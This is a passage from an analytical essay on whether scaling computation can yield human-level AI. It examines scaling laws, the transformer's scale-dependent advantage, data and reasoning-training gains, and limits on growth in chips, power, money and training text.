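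The wider evolutionary record also suggests that enlarging a brain increases intelligence only when the brain's design suits it. Elephants and whales evolved brains much larger than a person's without reaching human intelligence, and by Herculano-Houzel's counts they have fewer cortical neurons than great apes. Looking only at the human line would hide this dependence on design, because humans are a case in which enlargement worked.

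So the inference to machines depends on whether current software is comparable to an ape's brain. An ape can already learn throughout its life, remember particular events for years, pursue a goal through several steps and find its way around an unfamiliar place. Demis Hassabis's list of what AI may still lack, which includes better memory, long-term planning and continual learning, consists largely of things that apes can do to some degree. Evolution had tuned these abilities before the human brain began to expand, so the expansion is no evidence that size creates them.

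Language models started with fluent language, which no ape has, so it would be wrong to call them less advanced than apes or to assume that they must acquire abilities in the order animals did. Daniel Kokotajlo points out that evolution produces intricate designs even where simple ones would do, which suggests that a machine might not need all of an ape's tuning. But if a machine succeeds without that tuning, it will have taken a different route from human evolution, and the human example can't show in advance that this route leads to human-level intelligence.

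Cantlon and Piantadosi's first prediction suggests a way to check whether a machine only needs enlarging. If human abilities grew out of smaller versions in other primates, such a machine should show at least some success at every major kind of human intellectual work. Weak performance that improves with size would fit the comparison with apes. If an ability stays completely absent as models grow, that would suggest that, for that ability, engineers are still working on the part of the design that evolution had finished before the first humans appeared.

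## How much progress came from scale and how much from new designs

Engineers can test the extension premise on machines more directly than biologists can test it on apes. They can enlarge a network without changing its design, or change the design while keeping the amount of computation constant, and see what improves. Both kinds of experiment suggest that scale accounts for much of the progress in language models, but that how much scale helped depended heavily on one new design, the transformer, introduced in 2017.

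### What the first scaling laws held fixed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers at OpenAI to predict the next token in text from the web. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The basic design and the source of the text stayed the same, and most runs used passages of the same length. The error, which measures how much the next token surprises the model on average, fell smoothly with computation:

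L ∝ C^(−0.05)

This curve has no floor, although the team acknowledged that the error must level off eventually because nobody can predict language perfectly. Since 0.05 is one twentieth, cutting the error by a factor of r takes r²⁰ times the computation. Halving it takes about a million times as much. Equal steps also get more expensive along the way:

| Fall in error | Computation multiplied by |
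|---|---|
| 3.0 to 2.7 | 8 |
| 2.7 to 2.4 | 11 |
| 2.4 to 2.1 | 14 |
| 2.1 to 1.8 | 22 |

All four steps together take about 27,000 times the original computation. With a floor in the formula, the later steps would cost even more.

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the arrangement of a network's parameters while keeping their number fixed, and found that the arrangement hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. People who think design is unimportant can fairly cite this result, but it only compares transformers with other transformers.

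The same paper compares transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must store everything it may need later in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where there was more to remember. Choosing a transformer over an LSTM therefore mattered more than the details of the transformer's design.

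### How to spend the computation

A laboratory with ten times the computation can train a larger network, train on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the formula

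L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters come out of the fit. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size and the third is the error due to limited data. Making the network bigger does nothing for the third term.

They tested their conclusion on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. According to their fit, Gopher's limited size added only about 0.05 to its error, while its limited data added about 0.25. They then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

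Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the earlier advice partly to experiments on small networks, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and partly to a training schedule that did not change with the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues' curves fit their data very well but still led to poor advice about how to build much larger models. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that extends a scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it.

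*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other researchers have since confirmed that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate, though higher-quality text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule as 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Developers now often go far past 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

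The Chinchilla correction needed no new architecture, so it counts as scaling under the definition used here. But researchers had to discover it, and laboratories that enlarged GPT-3 in the old proportions would have wasted much of their computation.

### Counting the gains from better algorithms

Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if the method reaches the same performance with half the computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and token of text contributes more to performance every year. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months.

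From 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while the computation used for training grew about a millionfold. Together they give a 22-billion-fold gain, and growth in computation accounts for about 58 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues, using another method that averages over the different orders in which one could add the improvements, credited 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance to scale and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

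Their result supports the claim that human-level AI is "mainly a matter of scale", if that means scale contributed the larger share of progress, but it has serious weaknesses. The researchers never saw a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data. New methods and larger networks also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing improvements by experiment. They began with ablations, in which they put back the old version of one component in a working system and measured how much more computation the system needed to perform as well. A transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed 1.44 times as much computation with the old method of encoding word order, 1.17 times as much with the old activation function (the adjustment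 each unit makes to its total), and 1.67 times as much with the old procedure for updating the parameters. It needed the most, 1.87 times as much, when they moved the step that keeps numbers inside the network at a manageable size back to its old position.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. The test would therefore exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test raised the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

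### An advantage that grows with scale

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformers' error fell faster as computation increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports the figures from the first version of the paper. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, a transformer did as well as an LSTM with 6 times the computation. With 10¹⁷ FLOP, it did as well as an LSTM with 28 times as much. Extending the curves beyond the experiments to the training scale of 2017 gives an advantage of about 91 times.

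The advantage grows because the two curves have different slopes. In the current version of the paper, the part of the error above the floor falls as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times the computation, an LSTM therefore needs

10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24 times as much

so each tenfold increase makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the brain-similarity experiments, vision architectures became more alike with more training, but here scale drove two architectures further apart.

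By extending the curves and adding published estimates, the team could explain most of the missing gains. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930. The current version of the full paper has a lower total, 3,360, and reduces the advantage in 2017 from 91 to 77. It breaks down the gain at the training scale of 2023 as roughly

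352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is for replacing the LSTM with the transformer, 3.7 is for the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 is for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the total comes from the two improvements whose value grows with scale.

These results support both sides. The transformer was a new design, and without it the last decade's growth in computation would have produced much less progress. But its advantage was modest at small scale, and nearly all of its value appeared only as laboratories trained larger models. No single percentage can divide the credit fairly, because the gain credited to the switch in design depends on when it is made. It is about 8 if the switch comes before scaling up and several hundred if it comes after.

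The transformer may not have been essential in principle. Gundlach and colleagues found about the same floor for both designs. If they are right, a big enough LSTM would eventually match any transformer, unlike a design that stops improving below the human level. But if the slopes held up to Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an LSTM would need at least ten thousand times as much computation to match it. So a proponent of scale in 2016 could have been right that enlarging the LSTM would work but wrong about the size premise, because the machines required were out of reach.

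The scale argument also gets some support from the fact that designs that benefit from scale become easier to notice as computers get faster. More computing power doesn't remove the need for a new design, but it can make a good one easier to recognize. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by roughly 100 times instead of 1,000. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar claim about engines and crude aircraft.

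### How far the curves can stretch

Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, then drew conclusions about training runs more than a hundred thousand times larger. Anson Ho, whose estimate they were trying to explain, calls this "heroically extrapolating" in a piece for Epoch AI. He finds the general idea plausible, partly because other studies have also found that some architectures scale better than others, but he doesn't want to rely too much on one paper.

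Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

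They may also have underestimated other improvements. They assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts of the network. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. These figures don't agree well, but both studies found that the gain grows with scale. If so, the transformer wasn't the only design change whose value depended on scale.

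Ho also criticizes his own earlier work for treating all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. His best guess now is that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year when training after the initial text prediction is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher rate of decline for the smallest training run that reaches an ability others have already achieved. These estimates are too far apart to justify much confidence in an exact division between scale and methods.

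The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the architecture used as a baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year and changes nothing else. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its measured efficiency would improve by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers it would not improve at all, if they are right that mixture-of-experts gives a fixed twofold gain. A forecaster could easily mistake the 63 percent for a steady supply of new ideas and so count scale twice, once as growth in computation and again as progress in algorithms.

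AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer but including rough allowances for methods that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He puts other progress in separate categories: ways to handle much longer texts, better use of particular chips, better data, and new kinds of training that have no natural measure of efficiency. Gains from better chip use are limited, because a program can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.

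His test case is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might be

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (use of chips) × 8 (data) = 600

He chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model, so the individual numbers are guesses. The case is still a useful check because both models exist and people know roughly what each cost. The case also suggests that dividing progress into scale and design leaves out something important.

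### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child prepared for an exam since birth. He relies more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence, and suggests testing his claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

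For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the computation, while newer recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the computation. The two gains were mostly independent.

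This is consistent with the transformer being important, because every recipe they tested was a transformer. It is also consistent with the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, which measured error on a fixed collection of text and so couldn't detect the benefit of better text. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They think many newer recipes were valuable mainly because they kept large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't show.

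Better data complicates the scale argument because it is neither more of anything nor a new architecture. For the extension premise, the most important question is how broadly the improvement spreads. If good text on many subjects makes a model better at tasks nobody prepared it for, the model is learning something general. If each new skill needs its own examples, people are supplying the other functions one at a time, and size alone isn't producing them.

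Millidge leans towards the second view. He notes that companies pay experts to write problems and worked solutions, and build imitation websites where models can practise. This reminds him of the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules, and made him think human-level AI was slightly further away than he had thought. Ho is less pessimistic because he thinks models generalise to some extent beyond the tests their developers have in mind.

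### Training models to reason

Since 2024, laboratories have also trained language models to reason before they answer. The training works roughly like this:

1. A model that has already learned to predict text gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. It writes many attempts, each with a long series of intermediate steps.
3. A program checks the final answers.
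4. Training changes the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

After training on enough problems, the model tends to break a task into parts, check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck, even if nobody showed it how to do so on that kind of problem. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that on three difficult tests of science and mathematics, the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more initial training. But a model that writes thousands of extra words needs more computation for every answer.

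There is a good case for calling this scaling. The underlying network is still a transformer, and reinforcement learning is decades old. The method also seems to need a capable model to start from. In a thousand attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce about ten successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none. Forethought's essay cites suggestive evidence that small models benefit much less, though no one has measured how the gain changes with scale as carefully as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

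It is arguably a new method because it changes what the model learns to do. Predicting human text rewards a model for writing what a person would probably have written next, whereas this training rewards it for being right. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into this later stage of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still an improvement, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that laboratories only make the same thing bigger.

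Reasoning training is best described as a new method that scale made useful, much like the transformer. It is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the extension premise, which holds that the recipe behind GPT-3 only needed to be scaled up. It is compatible with a looser version that allows changes in training but not in architecture. Proponents should choose one version in advance, to avoid the ambiguity that Ilya Sutskever found in the word "scaling".

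New methods can also make scaling seem to improve AI faster than it does. Laboratories at first used little computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that progress may slow once this stage uses all the computation available. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, reports that the later stages of training have started to use as much computation as the initial stage, or more, so there is much less room for further rapid increases of this kind.

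### What researchers expect from more computation

The best-known argument for relying on computation is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that made better use of faster computers had repeatedly outperformed those programs. He singled out two such methods, search and learning.

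Sutton recommends looking for methods that keep improving with more computation, but unlike the scale argument, his lesson doesn't imply that any existing method will be enough. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn from what people have written instead of from the consequences of their own actions, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Reasoning training partly addresses his criticism, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it still stops learning once people start using it.

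Genewein and colleagues explain that more search doesn't always mean more intelligence, because brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from methods that search more efficiently. A brute-force program that looks for the best combination of n objects must check 2ⁿ possibilities, so a thousand times the computation lets it handle only about ten more objects. Many scheduling and packing problems are like this, and in practice people solve them with shortcuts that find good answers without checking every possibility.

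A defender of scale can reply that training itself produces shortcuts. A strong chess network can evaluate a position without examining most of the possible moves, and larger networks may find better shortcuts for other problems. This reply is good where training provides plenty of examples or a reliable score, but weaker for tasks such as running a company, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret.

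Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach, including reasoning training, is not enough for human-level AI. They list continual learning, better memory and reliable decisions in changing environments among the missing parts. They offer no survey to support the consensus, and their paper is mainly about what happens after AI reaches human level. But they work at a company that spends heavily on scaling, so they have no obvious motive to understate what scale can do.

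Sutskever has similar doubts about scale. Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, is more pessimistic. He has argued for years that larger language models will not reach human level, because a machine needs an internal model of the physical world to plan and to predict the effects of its actions. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company based on that idea, so, like Sutskever, he has money and reputation at stake.

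These researchers all expect new methods to be necessary, but they disagree about how new. Genewein and colleagues think that reaching human level will require some changes that build on the present approach, which they distinguish from complete replacements. If such changes are enough, as they were for reasoning, today's scaling laws will remain a rough guide to what more computation can achieve. But a new design can improve at a different rate as computation increases, so these laws will be a poor guide if the missing method is as big a departure as the transformer was from the LSTM. Human-level AI could then need far less computation than anyone would estimate from today's models.

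## Whether computing power will keep growing fast enough

Nooses supported the growth premise, that computing power will keep growing until there is enough for human-level AI, by pointing to decades of exponential growth in computing. But "exponential growth" can refer to at least three quantities, which grow at different rates and for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the institute updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

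| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49× since 2023 | 7× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 98× |
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5× since 2020 | 3,125× |

Computation per dollar, the measure closest to what people usually mean by the history of computing, grows because engineers design better chips. The total computing power sold grows faster because companies also spend more on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Combined with 49 percent annual growth in computation per dollar, that would multiply the total by roughly 2.5 each year. The computation used in the largest training runs grows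 even faster because developers devote a bigger share of the chips to one run and let it run for longer.

So past improvements in hardware support only the slowest of these rates. Training computation has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

The fivefold figure has a 90 percent range of 4 to 6, but Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and may be slowing further. Epoch AI says the evidence for a further slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

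### How long one run can outgrow the supply

A training run can only use chips that exist. If its computation grows 5 times a year and the world's supply of chips grows 2.5 times, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. Going from 1 to 10 percent would take

log 10 / log (5 / 2.5) ≈ 3.3 years

and another 3.3 years would bring it to 100 percent.

The starting point of 1 percent is realistic. Grok 4's training in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI uses as its unit, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the run lasted 100 days and the chips averaged 40 percent of their full speed, it needed about 145,000 of them. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. The total in the middle of the year was therefore probably about 12 million, and the run would have used about 1.2 percent of it.

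It is also reasonable to expect trouble when a single training run needs 10 percent of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips for everything it did. About half of its computation that year went to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research computation went to experiments rather than final training runs. A run that size would have left OpenAI little for its customers or its other research.

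The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it from everyone else, and they are doing so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the supply.

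### The longest useful training run

Developers can also get more computation from the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. While this continues, a run's share of the world's chips has to grow by a factor of only 1.43 a year to keep up the fivefold trend, so it would take about 6.5 years instead of 3.3 to rise from 1 to 10 percent.

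But runs can become too long to be worthwhile, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date and has to choose how long to train it. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L is worth

L · e^(−gL)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

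On the current trend, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the same formula gives only 4.6 months, which the trend would have passed in mid-2025. The 4.6-month figure is probably too short, because some of those gains come from later stages of training, which a company can add to a model it has already started.

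When runs stop getting longer, growth of 5 times a year falls to about 3.6 times unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

### Electricity and construction

The power needed to train a leading model was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, even though chips did about 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year. The largest data centres now draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. If the power needed keeps doubling every year from one gigawatt in 2026, it will reach 16 gigawatts in 2030, the top of that range.

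That is a lot for one project but not for a large country. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI as a whole already uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, which makes the power easier to find but the chips harder to synchronize.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that longer construction times would also slow growth if companies wait to see what one generation of models earns before ordering the next data centre. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but large clusters usually take one or two years, and the biggest sites can take longer. One of the article's examples was Meta's Hyperion site, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, so construction has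 been less of an obstacle there than the article suggested.

Some of the hardware for the next few years' growth is already built. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed for 8.6 months, it could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 27 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

### Money

The cost of training the largest models has been growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would go from $1 billion to over $500 billion in five years.

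Companies have so far been able to pay for more computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that five of the largest companies would soon spend more on construction and equipment than their operations bring in. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on borrowing.

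Lenders have been willing to finance more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. The chip company Broadcom, which benefits from the sale, promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

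That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantees would be least reliable if demand for AI fell sharply, which is when lenders would most need them. Anthropic's revenue, Broadcom's sales and the resale value of the chips would probably fall together.

Over a longer period, the size of the world economy limits spending more than lenders' caution does. Spending that starts at 1 percent of world output and grows 70 percent a year would exceed all of today's output in less than nine years. It can keep growing at that rate only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. The total stock would still increase, since most existing chips would keep running while new ones arrived.

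### Text to train on

A shortage of data would reduce what extra computing power achieves, though it wouldn't stop computing power from growing. If parameters and text should grow at the same rate, as the Chinchilla experiments implied, then using 5 times as much computation each year calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year. After five years, that would be more than 50 times as much text, which is much faster growth than people's writing could supply.

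*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and had enough training text. It expects a model of 2028 to use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP but have 4.5 times less text than would be ideal, and leaves open how much this shortage would reduce the benefit of the extra computation. These figures are guesses because the companies don't publish how much computation or text they use. Developers can reuse text, generate more with existing models, or put the computation into reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on more text from the web. All three are already common, so a shortage of text is more likely to make scaling less efficient than to end it.

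Forecasters broadly agree about the growth of computing power to 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip production, data and latency (the unavoidable delays between steps of a computation), and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run, and would be reached by the end of 2030 if the size of training runs tripled each year from mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion, but warned that investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips and energy could run short.

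Even a financial crash might delay growth in computing power by only a year. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion of these limits, estimates that a crash could leave the models of 2031 with a third of the computation they would otherwise have. That gap is one year's growth if computation triples annually.

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

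### Moravec's cheap machines

Hans Moravec, who put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of binary digits in each number. Many AI calculations use 16-digit numbers, so $1,000 buys

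1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ operations per second

This is very close to Moravec's figure, nearly three decades after he made the forecast. The comparison somewhat favors him, because it uses the chips' maximum speed and leaves out the rest of the computer. Nobody can buy a small fraction of an H100 either, and a whole one cost about $26,000 in 2025. Inflation counts in the other direction, having roughly halved the value of $1,000 since 1998. His forecast was right to within a small factor, and more accurate than his 2009 revision. Grace reports that he decided then that it would take another 20 or 30 years, because computers had been getting cheaper more slowly.

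At the same prices, chips for Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would cost about $11,000, and chips for a higher estimate of 10¹⁷ would cost about $1.1 million.

Moravec's success only weakly supports the scale argument, though, because a machine can be worth building even if it costs more than $1,000. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. She thought someone would build a human-level machine by the time it cost $1 million. In 2015, computing power equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain already cost about $3 an hour, yet human-level AI had not appeared.

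### A forecast of less than 1 percent

Computing costs were one reason Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were so pessimistic in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their standard was AI doing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is stricter than Ajeya Cotra's. They listed ten necessary steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 percent. They gave a 16 percent chance that running such a system would become cheap enough, and a 46 percent chance that the world would build enough chips and power stations.

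One analysis puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second and concludes that computing must become about 100,000 times cheaper. It forecasts that hardware will improve by 27 percent a year, which would multiply computation per dollar by only about 120 in 20 years.

That rate was reasonable. Epoch AI estimated 35 percent a year for hardware in its study of training time, and its figure since 2023 is 49 percent. But 49 percent a year gives a factor of only 2,900 in 20 years, so underestimating the rate wouldn't by itself overturn their conclusion.

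Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of the brain's computation matters far more, because it is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. With his figure, the shortfall disappears. Their estimate also looks high compared with what AI companies do with their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, that is enough for 2 to 17 human brains, yet about half of it served around a billion users. This shows that a lot of useful intellectual work needs much less computation than they assumed, though it doesn't show how much the hardest human work needs, because most of those users ask for a few minutes of work at a time.

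Software efficiency has also improved faster than hardware prices have fallen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about seven years. However, these are prices for things AI could already do, and nobody can measure the price of an ability that no system has yet.

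Their doubts about raising $100 billion to $1 trillion have held up worst, since AI companies and their suppliers now spend close to $1 trillion a year.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how the forecast multiplied the probabilities of its steps. It gave a 60 percent chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms in time, then allowed for failure at later steps because those algorithms might be too expensive to run. The reader asked what the 60 percent meant if it could include algorithms that were useless in practice. Multiplying is valid if each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps, but that is hard to do consistently. For example, if researchers do find the right algorithms, they will probably have found them by running them, which makes an impossibly high cost less likely.

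Still, computing is only about half of their case. If one treats both hardware steps as certain, the total rises from 0.4 percent to

0.4 ÷ (0.16 × 0.46) ≈ 5 percent

The rest of their pessimism concerns software, robots, regulation, wars and other possible disruptions, which better chips wouldn't remove.

### How much more growth the premise needs

The growth premise doesn't need exponential growth to continue indefinitely, only until training runs are large enough. The wait depends on how much larger they have to become:

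| Further increase needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 10,000× | 5.7 | 10 | 23 |
| 1 million× | 8.6 | 15 | 34 |
| 1 billion× | 13 | 23 | 51 |

Computing power can probably keep growing fivefold a year for only a few more years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year depends on spending that can't keep rising at its current rate for a decade without an economic transformation. Growth of about 1.5-fold a year requires only that chips keep improving and companies keep buying them.

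If human-level AI needs 100 times Grok 4's computation, computing power will very likely grow fast enough, since Colossus 2 could already provide about a quarter of that in one long run. Cotra's lowest neural-network estimate, after allowing for better algorithms, was roughly 100 times Grok 4's computation. Her highest was about a billion times Grok 4's computation, and growth in hardware alone would take half a century to provide that increase once spending levelled off. Better algorithms could shorten the wait a great deal, but a forecast that relies on them is no longer mainly about computing power.

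The coming slowdown also affects when human-level AI is most likely to arrive. If training runs grow 5 times larger each year, they become ten times larger every 17 months. If they grow 1.5 times larger each year, the same increase takes almost six years. Someone who thinks each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that produces human-level AI should therefore expect it to be about four times as likely to arrive in a year of fast growth as in a year of slow growth. By the same reasoning, if it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could be a long way off.

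## What AI in 2026 shows about general ability

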